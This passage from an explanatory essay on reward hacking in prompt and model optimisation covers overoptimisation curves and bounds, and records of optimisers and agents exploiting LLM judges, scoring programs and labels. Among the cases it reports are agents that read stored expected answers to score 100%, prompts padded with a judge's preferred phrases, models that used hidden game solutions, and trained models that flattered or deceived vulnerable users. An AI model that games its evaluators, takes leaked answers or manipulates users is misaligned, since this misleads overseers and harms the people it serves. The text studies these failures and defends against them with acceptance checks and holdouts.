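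Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If the available policies include every mixture of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same value. This holds even among policies that already score well. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from a perfect ranking and may be simpler. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, so this result applies to them. But the proof constructs the proxy by altering the true measure, which the shop does not have.

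These results are weaker than they may appear. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because one badly ranked pair is enough to make a measure hackable, even if no optimiser would ever encounter it. They also stress that a hackable measure may never be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

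### The curve from 2022

The classic measurements, from the GPT-3 era, are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality throughout optimisation would have cost too much, so the study used a large "gold" model in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of replies, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its choices from 90,000 comparisons. The optimiser received only the proxy's scores.

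They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n replies and a program returns the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original by the *KL divergence*:

d = average over requests of Σ π(a | x) × ln[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)]

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. For the claim about the coat, which the old prompt paid 10% of the time and the new one would pay 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. If one request in five is like this and nothing else changes, d is 0.27.

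As d grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: α√d − βd

reinforcement learning: √d × (α − β ln √d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at √d = α/2β and falls to zero at √d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than guessing.

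Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, each 10-point gain in score would bring a 5-point gain in quality on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may reward length well beyond the point where it helps.

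The study used another model's judgments as its measure of "true" quality and trained the proxies on judgments from that same model, so the curve is weak evidence of where the peak would lie if people judged the replies. Gao and colleagues also warn against extending the curve to systems that can deliberately manipulate their evaluator.

### What later work changed

The shape of the curve is not universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting high-scoring outputs must eventually do harm, and Wahi notes that the paper's analysis allows quality to rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and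 then recover.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on divergence from the starting model worked like stopping early and did not improve the best results. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of such a penalty depends on how common extreme errors in the score are. A suitable penalty allows real improvement if these errors are very rare, but if they are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies can earn an unlimited score while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, though they expect that future measures may not.

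Those extreme errors are hard to find beforehand. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites work that traces the harm to the very highest scores, which go to outputs the starting model rarely produces, so a test on ordinary outputs will contain few of them.

The newest result links the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data behind the measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

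√min(ln C, d)

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once d exceeds about ln C, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly. Doubling the comparisons raises the useful limit on d by only ln 2, or about 0.7. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln C, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

In their experiments with modern open models, this curve fitted the best achievable results closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons contained random errors, so the curve's exact form is uncertain. A large model again supplied the true scores. The tests covered selection and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, but no actual training of the optimised policy.

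### A bound on the added error

Wahi uses the same divergence to bound the error that optimisation can add. His single-author paper proposes a framework and reports no new experiments with language models, but the bound has a short proof.

1. Let e(x, a) = s(x, a) − q(x, a) be the measure's error on one output, and let M be the difference between its largest and smallest possible values.
2. The gap g(π) is the average of e. If a policy moves a share t of its probability from some outputs to others, this average changes by at most M × t.
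3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that t is at most √(d/2).

Therefore

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(d/2)

Suppose the refund judge never underrates a reply but sometimes overrates one, by as much as 1 on its scale from 0 to 1. Then M = 1, and at d = 0.02 optimisation can have added at most 0.10 to the error. If the score rose by 0.15, at least 0.05 of the gain must be real, ignoring noise from the sample of requests.

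The bound on added error soon becomes too loose to be useful as the divergence grows. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence of best-of-n selection is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that Gao and colleagues had treated as exact. For n = 16 this limit is 1.84, which gives a bound on added error of about 0.96, just below the maximum possible increase of 1. Even for the corrected rule on faulty goods, where d = 0.27, the bound allows an added error of 0.37. If a judge errs in both directions, M can be as large as 2, which doubles all these figures for added error.

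A tight limit on d would therefore exclude hacked prompts and some of the most valuable corrections. The bound also applies only to the measure's error, so it does not guarantee that a policy close to the original is good.

### Five replies and two faulty judges

A small example from Wahi shows that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to danger. A model has five possible outputs, each with a known probability, true reward and scores under two proxies. The outputs are abstract, but they could be replies to a refund request.

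| Reply | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard refusal, no reason given | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2. Reasonable decision, poorly explained | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3. Right decision, clearly explained | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4. Doubtful decision, quotes the terms | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5. Wrong decision, quotes the terms at length | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

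Proxy A overrates two rare replies, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The probability of each result under best-of-n selection is easy to calculate. For example, under proxy A, reply 5 is selected whenever it appears at least once among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The next table gives the average score and true reward.

| n | Score, proxy A | True reward, proxy A | Score, proxy B | True reward, proxy B |
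|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, selection first replaces bad replies with good ones. The true reward peaks near 0.68 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as selection picks overrated replies more often. The score does not show when this decline begins. Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the start because the overrated reply is common enough to find without searching.

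At its best point under proxy A, the policy has moved a long way from the start (d is about 1.1). Under proxy B, it has moved only 0.17 at n = 2, and the true reward has already dropped by more than 40%. The bound holds in both cases. It allows 0.75 of added error under A, compared with an actual 0.10, and 0.27 under B, compared with an actual 0.23.

The numbers are invented, so they show what can happen but not how often. They still undermine the idea that staying close to a working prompt keeps an optimiser safe.

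### Weights, selection and prompts

Selection, training and prompt changes can all produce outputs that the score overrates, but they do so differently. Selection can return only what the model already writes, so it needs many candidates to find a rare one. Reply 5 has an 8% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and a 72% chance among 256. Training can make a rare output common, and the resulting weights are hard to interpret. An optimised prompt is readable, but a bad sentence in it affects every later request.

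Limiting how much a prompt's text changes does not limit how far the assistant's behaviour diverges. Adding "not" to "pay refunds requested within 30 days" could make an assistant that paid 95% of those claims pay only 5%. The divergence on those requests would be 2.65, more than best-of-16 selection can produce. Adding three hundred words about courtesy, however, might not change any decisions. Limits on each round can also allow large changes to the text, because one "edit" may replace a whole paragraph and twenty small edits may rewrite the prompt. Wahi still considers such limits useful because short changes are easier to review, but the shop has to run the new prompt to learn how much the assistant's behaviour has changed.

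Wahi tests a stand-in for a limited prompt on the five replies. The stand-in can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under proxy A, it ends with a true reward of 0.60 because it can't put all the probability on reply 5. Under proxy B, it ends at 0.04. The restriction helps only where the overrated replies are hard to reach. Real prompts do not follow this formula, so the result is not evidence that prompt optimisation is safer than training.

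A method that can produce every policy another method can, and others, has a worst case at least as bad, though in practice its search may never find it. Wahi cites *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. A widely quoted 25-fold gap comes from that paper's social-media example, and Wahi cautions against treating it as a general ratio.

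Many systems combine the methods, which can multiply the risks. Suppose a new prompt makes reply 5 ten times as common, raising its probability from 0.5% to 5%. Under proxy A, best-of-16 selection will now return it 56% of the time instead of 8%. The limit of 1.84 still holds, but it applies to the distance from the new prompt's output, and the shop can't get the total distance just by adding the distance between the two prompts. If the shop later trains a model on the selected replies, the wrong decision becomes part of the weights, and deleting the sentence that made it common will no longer remove it.

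## Recorded cases of optimisers exploiting their measures

Optimisers in working systems have also found outputs that their measures overrate. The fullest record is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's field report on several months in 2026 spent running optimisers on prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating software. The measures failed in eleven ways, because of faults in the judge, the scoring program, the labels or the files that agents could open.

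Wahi is the only author, the systems are private, and all the models come from one family. The ten test suites have between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, and each score comes from a single run. The report is therefore better evidence that a failure happened than of how large the effect was.

### Words that raised a judge's score

In the compliance reviews, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the offending words and explain the problem. A judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's, and sometimes failed good explanations because they used different words. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewer thought the target belonged in another type of contract, while the agent pointed out that the contractor could not control it. The judge failed the agent because its explanation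 lacked a standard phrase.

The optimiser exploited this weakness without any hint that it existed. It told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects, which was its main task. Some of the newly passing explanations may have deserved to pass all along, given how the judge treated the revenue target. A refund prompt could exploit a judge in the same way by opening every email with "In accordance with our terms", whether or not the decision followed the terms.

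Wahi's judges also made errors that no optimiser is known to have exploited. One gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would run out of memory under sustained load, where a human expert gave 1. Another program contained passwords and hid every error, and the judge praised its error handling as defensive. In a contract review, an agent reported an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal instead of a stray semicolon, and the judge failed it. An optimiser that relied on these verdicts could learn to produce tidy code that crashes, or to prioritise punctuation mistakes over unlawful terms.

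### A broken prompt that won

In an early version of the system, an optimiser was tuning a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of software, from 1 to 5, closer to those of experts. One edit replaced the entire marking scheme with a placeholder, and the judge then wrote prose with no ratings. The scoring program found no ratings, so it recorded a 3 for every quality without flagging the problem. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt as its best candidate. A person later discovered the mistake.

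An optimiser that minimises average error can choose a program that gives every email the same mark. Suppose the refund shop's employee gives four draft emails marks of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. It ranks them in the same order as the employee but is always one point too generous, so its average error is 1. A program that gives every email a 3 has an average error of only 0.5, so the optimiser would choose it, even though it can't tell a good email from a bad one.

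Scoring programs can also reject good work. The field report describes a prompt that asked for findings in a list. The agent's findings were correct, but the program expected a different format and crashed, which could give a working prompt a score of zero. Another program checked quotations by dividing the number of words that the agent and the reviewer had both quoted by the number that either had quoted, and it required at least 0.5. If the reviewer quotes a 60-word passage and the agent quotes only the 25 words that matter, the agent scores 25/60, or 0.42, and fails. An optimiser could raise this score by making the agent quote more padding.

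### A wrong label that removed correct rules

In another of Wahi's systems, a program turned reviewers' comments into labels. When it did not find a particular piece of text, it recorded the clause as acceptable, even if the reviewer had written that it was not. It therefore labelled an agreement "compliant" when the required tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the false alarm as a fault in the prompt and deleted the tax rules, which made the agent match the labels more closely but review agreements less well.

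The same error would reverse the first result in the refund shop. With correct labels, the old prompt scored 14 out of 20 and the new one 17, because the new one paid four valid claims for faulty goods. If a program had wrongly labelled those four claims "refuse", the old prompt would have scored 18 and the new one 13, and the optimiser would have rejected the new prompt. Random labelling errors make two prompts harder to tell apart, but when the errors all go in the same direction, the worse prompt can score higher.

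Under another mistaken label, an agent could pass only by reporting the full stop in a standard opening sentence as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so every agent should have failed the case, but in some runs agents passed it.

### Agents with the answers in reach

Those agents could access stored results from earlier tests, which included the expected answers. In six suites, runs that exploited this access scored 100%. The table shows the scores after Wahi removed the stored results and the agents' file tools.

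| Suite | Cases | Score without access |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 68.1% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 78.9% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 70.6% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 35.3% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 88.9% |

When agents had access to the answers, one that could solve only 6 of 17 cases without them scored as well as one that could solve 8 of 9. These scores would have been useless to an optimiser because every prompt would have seemed perfect.

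The table may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the agents also lost tools they used for honest work. In one test without tools, agents kept trying to open a reference file, and four cases ran out of time until Wahi's system changed the prompt. The agents exploited the measure here, and the optimiser only received the false scores. But an optimiser could make such behaviour permanent by writing it into the prompt. Three of the edits Wahi's optimisers proposed told agents to read files or run commands, though the report does not say that the aim was to find answers.

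Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking sorts exploits into four levels: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, and changes to the test environment. They argue that exploits move up these levels as models become more capable. Wahi's systems, using models from a single family, produced both borrowed vocabulary and stolen answers within months, so a team may not see the milder exploits first.

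### Six rounds of judge tuning

The field report describes six attempts to improve the instructions of the faulty judge that rated software, using 54 collections of code. An exact match means the judge gave the same mark as the label.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to make it less generous | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
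| 3 | A maximum mark for server code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum mark for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, then the mark | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of new marking rules achieved almost nothing. The sixth round kept the rules unchanged but made the judge write its reasons before its mark. According to Wahi, a model that gives its mark first then writes reasons to justify it. Wahi concludes that constraining how a judge works does more than advising it on what to value.

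The evidence for that lesson is weaker than it looks, because it is a single result from a small collection and the reported 9.3-point gain in round 6 is measured against round 5, the worst of the six. With the round 6 instructions, the judge matched three more of the 54 labels than with the original instructions. That improvement may well be real, since repeating an unchanged test in this project usually changed results by no more than one case, and the average error also fell.

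The labels are also a problem, because senior engineers marked only 15 of the 54 collections. A model marked the other 39 after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Most of the table therefore measures how well the judge agrees with another model, and a change that made the judge share that model's mistakes would count as progress.

Tuning a judge's instructions on a small set can produce false gains, as it can with any prompt. The judge's exact agreement was 80% on the 15 collections used for tuning (the report also gives this number as 10), but only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 and on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of this drop may come from the change from engineers' labels to a model's, rather than from overfitting.

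### Prompts stricter than the task

Even a program that checks requirements perfectly can reward changes that nobody wanted. *PrefPO* gives examples from its 148 writing tasks with checkable requirements. One task asked for at least 50 sentences, and the optimiser TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Other rewritten prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the task allowed.

TextGrad's most extreme case was a request for a poem about two people in a coffee shop that had to end with a specified sentence. Its prompt grew to 4,002 characters, banned apostrophes and accented letters throughout the poem, and required the model to inspect every character before replying. PrefPO's prompt for the same task had 350 characters, and both prompts passed every time.

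*PrefPO* calls this *prompt hacking*, where a prompt adds restrictions beyond the stated criteria to make passing more likely. To measure it, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to examine each prompt three times and took the majority verdict. PrefPO-Minimal in the table is a version of their method that tells the optimiser to change as little as possible.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Average length compared with the original |
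|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | None, because of how the tasks were chosen | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

The researchers suspect that PrefPO hacks less because it rewrites only the losing prompt in each comparison, so restrictions have less chance to build up than when an optimiser keeps revising one prompt. They did not test this explanation.

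The flags are uncertain. GPT-4.1 flagged one original prompt, which asked for business ideas for developing regions, because it requested a reply in English, although that was not among the criteria. GPT-4.1 usually gave the same verdict all three times, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and no person checked its decisions. The researchers were also comparing their own method with a competitor. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

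An added restriction can raise the score without cheating. A reply with 65 sentences does meet a minimum of 50. The harm is to qualities that the program doesn't check. Suppose the refund shop requires emails of under 100 words, and the assistant exceeds the limit one time in five. An optimiser that lowers the assistant's limit to 60 words may raise the pass rate from 80% to 100%. If three customers in ten need a longer explanation, they will now get an incomplete one, and the score won't reflect this.

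### Feedback loops within a conversation

A model can exploit a measure without any lasting change to its prompt or weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 mark an essay from 1 to 10 and suggest improvements, and another copy rewrite it. They did this five times for each of 23 personal essays from college applications. People with humanities backgrounds then marked every version using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

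The judge gave the rewritten essays much higher marks than people did. People's marks fell for the final version, while the judge's stayed high. The exception was grammar and punctuation, which both the judge and people thought kept improving. Rules for punctuation leave less room for shared misunderstanding than rules for originality.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier discussion, gave marks close to human marks, so the inflation depended on the judge's part in the conversation. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. When the writer and the judge saw the same number of rounds, the judge's marks diverged from human marks, and the gap grew as they shared more history. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers think that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread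 the criteria in the same way.

GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and people's marks for its later versions rose, but later work gives reason to doubt that better models solve the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks with some incorrect tests. The models could change only their own code, and even recent ones often altered it to satisfy a wrong test. Suppose the refund shop wants a program that adds 30 days to a delivery date. For a delivery on 1 March, the right answer is 31 March. If a faulty test accepts only 30 March, a model that keeps revising its code until the test passes will produce a program that gives customers one day too few. Wahi's prompt lost its tax rules in much the same way.

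A model that remembers an exploit can keep using it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the hidden solution. They often played several games before discovering it, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again. The models carried their experience from game to game as text, as an optimiser does when it adds notes to a prompt. If a refund assistant stored the lesson "customers stop complaining when told that the decision is final", it could apply it in every later case.

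### When the score comes from people

The best-known case involving people's reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged anger and rash decisions. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company believed that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that adding them, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's explanation doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

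Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

Targeting of this kind is hard to find by checking a few cases. If 2% of the refund shop's customers give good ratings after being misled, a random sample of 20 conversations has a two in three chance of including none of them. Even if the assistant misled all of these customers, the average quality of its decisions would fall by at most 2 points. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training can produce this behaviour but not how many real users would reward it.

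In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for customers, votes and attention, again with simulated audiences, and measured what else changed.

| Setting | Gain in the target | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
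| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The harm figures are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting level. A rise of 188.6% would take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58.

Unlike Wahi's judge, which overrated explanations, these measures did not overrate sales or votes. The simulated customers did buy more, but the score gave no weight to honesty. Similarly, a refund prompt that wrongly told customers that refunds for faulty goods had a 30-day limit would reduce the shop's refund bill, and the accounts would record the saving correctly.

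### Whether cheating counts as success

A team that notices cheating still has to decide how to score it. Suppose an assistant attempts 100 test cases, solves 60 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 15. Its score is 85% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 80% (60 out of 75) if the team leaves out the cases where it cheated. An optimiser will favour prompts that encourage cheating if cheating counts as success, and avoid them if it counts as failure. Leaving the cases out can also reward cheating if the assistant cheats mainly on cases it would otherwise fail, because these then disappear from the average.

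All three rules require someone to recognise cheating when it happens. The same difficulty affects any attempt to say how common these failures are.

### How common are these failures?

In the field report, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes over about fifty rounds of optimisation, but most of these were not exploits. Six made the agent worse, including one that took a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told agents to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. Only the remaining two, the prompt without a marking scheme and the impossible case that an agent passed, clearly involved a false score. Even that count is doubtful, because the report lists that prompt among the automatic rejections but elsewhere credits a person with finding it.

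The project's largest run, which used 100 cases, had no such trouble, and no check rejected anything. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on 19 others. Wahi calls this the ordinary experience and warns readers not to use the list of failures to estimate how often they occur. In the later paper on weights, selection and prompts, Wahi treats the borrowed vocabulary as evidence of exploitation and the deleted tax rules as evidence of lost ability, but claims no controlled estimate from either.

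Published cases are a biased sample. Teams whose optimisers did not exploit their measures have little reason to write about it, so reports make exploits look more common than they are. Unnoticed exploits also go unreported, which has the opposite effect. Wahi noticed the empty gain in explanations because a second measure had not moved, and the stolen answers because one case was impossible. An exploit that improved every available measure would have been missed.

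The number of unnoticed exploits could be large. Suppose the refund shop accepts 50 edits and finds that 2 exploit its judge. If its checks catch 80% of exploits, there were probably 2 or 3 in all, but if they catch only 10%, there may have been about 20. The shop can't choose between these estimates until it knows what share of exploits its checks catch.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves and recording each use of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with seven recent agents that write machine-learning programs. Each agent repeatedly edits its program to raise a public test score until its time runs out. The test's answers are in a file that the agent may use only through the official scoring program. In one version of the experiment, the request includes nothing about valid methods. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also plants shortcuts, and two of its five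 models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, did not use the hidden Wordle solution. This is limited reassurance, because a model that used such a solution in 14% of attempts would still have about a one in twenty chance of not using it in 20 attempts.

Planted shortcuts measure only part of what the shop needs to know. The overall rate of exploitation is

P(exploit) = P(shortcut within reach) × P(use, if within reach)

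These experiments estimate how often optimisers exploit a reachable flaw, using measures that all contain one by design. The overall rate of exploitation also depends on how many measures have such a flaw. If one in five did, and optimisers exploited those flaws 60% of the time, the overall rate would be 12%. Nobody has measured how often the judges, labels and scoring programs that organisations use contain a reachable flaw, and Wahi's experience with ten suites at one organisation is not a basis for estimating it.

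Among studies of prompt optimisers, *PrefPO* comes closest to measuring how often they exploit their measures, because it examined prompts for all 148 tasks rather than only those that looked suspicious. The paper's results for TextGrad and the PrefPO optimiser differ by a factor of more than two on the same tasks, so a single rate for prompt optimisation would mean little even if the flags were accurate. To estimate the rate for its own optimiser, the refund shop would have to examine a random sample of its accepted edits, including those that seemed to work.

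## Deciding which changes to accept

The shop can find exploits it missed by examining a sample of accepted edits, but only after customers have received the bad decisions. To stop an exploit earlier, the shop needs a rule for accepting edits. If it accepts whichever prompt scores highest, any error that helps a bad edit win the search also gets that edit accepted.

### Guiding a search and permitting a change

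Suppose an optimiser writes 1,000 edits. Fifty are real improvements, another 50 exploit the judge, and the judge gives high scores to only these 100. If a team relies on the judge alone, half of the edits it accepts will be exploits. Suppose the team adds a second check, whose errors are unrelated to the judge's and which passes 80% of the improvements and 10% of the exploits. It then accepts 40 improvements and 5 exploits, so one accepted edit in nine is an exploit.

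The second check helps because the search favoured edits that benefited from the judge's errors, not the check's. It helps less if the optimiser can retry the check. With three independent attempts per edit, 27% of the exploits pass (1 − 0.9³), along with nearly all the improvements, and more than one in five accepted edits is an exploit. Even more exploits would pass if the optimiser learned from each rejection.

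The check that decides whether to accept a change must be harder for the optimiser to influence than the signal that guides its search. The guiding signal has to be detailed enough for the optimiser to find faults, and that detail reveals a good deal about how the signal works. The acceptance check reveals less because it only has to return a yes or a no. It can also be slow and expensive, since few candidates reach it.

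Wahi reorganised the systems in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* along these lines. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can open files or apply a change. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies an edit p only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where M(p) is 1 if the edit passes a set of mechanical checks and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves. The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The edit stays in place only if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before.

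That last condition is weaker than the rest because the training cases also guided the search. On its own, it would have accepted the prompt with vocabulary borrowed from the judge. Wahi's system also measures the pass rate on separate cases, but it only issues a warning if that rate falls.

### A few labels and many verdicts

An optimiser has less influence over an expert's labels than over a judge's verdicts, but labels are scarce. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. It takes the judge's average over many unlabelled cases and corrects it with the judge's average error on a few labelled ones:

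Ĵ = (1/N) × Σ f(unlabelled cases) + (1/n) × Σ (y − f)(labelled cases)

Here f is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), y is the person's verdict, N is the number of unlabelled cases and n is the number of labelled cases.

Suppose the judge passes 78% of the assistant's replies to 10,000 requests. On another 200 requests, the judge passes 80% and people pass 71%, so the judge's pass rate is 9 points too high. The corrected estimate is 78 − 9 = 69%.

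This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, provided that the 200 requests are a random sample of the same kind as the 10,000 and that nobody used them to tune the judge or the prompt. A poor judge only makes it noisier. The standard error is

√(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

Suppose the judge and people disagree on 15% of the labelled requests. The judge passes 24 replies that people fail, and fails 6 that people pass. The variance of the difference is then 0.15 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142, and the standard error is

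√(0.142/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/10,000) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 200 labels alone would give √(0.71 × 0.29/200), or 3.2 points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts have therefore improved the estimate about as much as 80 more labels would have.

The gain is small because almost all the remaining error comes from the 200 labelled cases. Even a million judge verdicts would leave the standard error at 2.7 points. A better judge would help far more. If the judge disagreed with 5% of the labels, the standard error would be 1.6 points, as low as nearly 800 labels would give without the judge. If it disagreed with 25%, the standard error would be 3.5 points, which is worse than using the 200 labels alone.

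A refinement called PPI++, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), avoids that last result by giving less weight to a judge that predicts people's verdicts badly. In the example it would give the judge a weight of about 0.69, which moves the estimate to 69.6% and cuts the standard error to 2.5 points. With unlimited verdicts, it multiplies the value of the labels by

1/(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example r is about 0.62, so 200 labels do the work of about 320. For them to do the work of 2,000, r would have to be about 0.95.

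The shop has to measure the correction again whenever the prompt changes. Suppose an optimiser writes a new prompt and the judge passes 84% of its replies. Subtracting the old correction of 9 points gives 75%, an apparent gain of 6 points. But the new replies may quote the shop's terms at length, which makes the judge more likely to pass them. When the new prompt is run on the 200 labelled requests, the judge passes 86% of the replies and people still pass 71%. The correction is now 15 points, which brings the estimate for the new prompt down to 69%, the same as for the old one.

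For decisions to pay or refuse, repeating the correction takes almost no work because the old labels still apply. For emails, people have to mark 200 new replies for every prompt, so the shop can do this only for a few finalists. Letting the optimiser search on the corrected score would be a mistake in any case, because with hundreds of prompts, much of the winner's lead would come from luck on the same 200 requests.

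### How a holdout wears out

A *holdout* is a set of cases that the shop keeps from the optimiser and uses only to check its results. The first check gives an unbiased estimate, but repeated checks gradually reveal the holdout's answers to the optimiser, even if it never sees the cases.

Suppose the holdout has 100 requests, and the shop should pay half of them and refuse the rest. An optimiser generates 101 meaningless rules, such as paying whenever the order number is odd. It tests each rule on the holdout and reverses those that score below 50%. The rules now average about 54% by luck. The optimiser then writes a prompt that follows the majority of the 101 rules. This prompt will score about 79% on the holdout but be right only half the time on new requests. The best single rule would score only about 62% on the holdout, so an optimiser that accumulates small lucky gains can overfit much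 more than one that just selects the best rule.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to answer many questions with one holdout. A program scores each candidate on both the training cases and the holdout. If the scores are close, the optimiser receives the training score, which gives it almost no new information. If they differ by more than a set margin, it receives the holdout score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the margin. For a candidate that scores 85% in training and 84% on the holdout, the optimiser would receive 85%. If the holdout score were 74%, it might receive 75%. The holdout becomes less reliable mainly through checks that detect overfitting, so the optimiser can use it for a very large number of other checks.

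The guarantees need thousands of cases, because noise in a small holdout would hide most real differences. A shop with 100 labelled requests can limit how many checks it runs. If it tells the optimiser only "accepted" or "rejected" and replaces the holdout after the first acceptance, the optimiser learns only that earlier attempts failed. Ten checks can then test only ten possible prompts, so allowing each check a 0.5% risk of a false acceptance keeps the total risk within the usual 5%.

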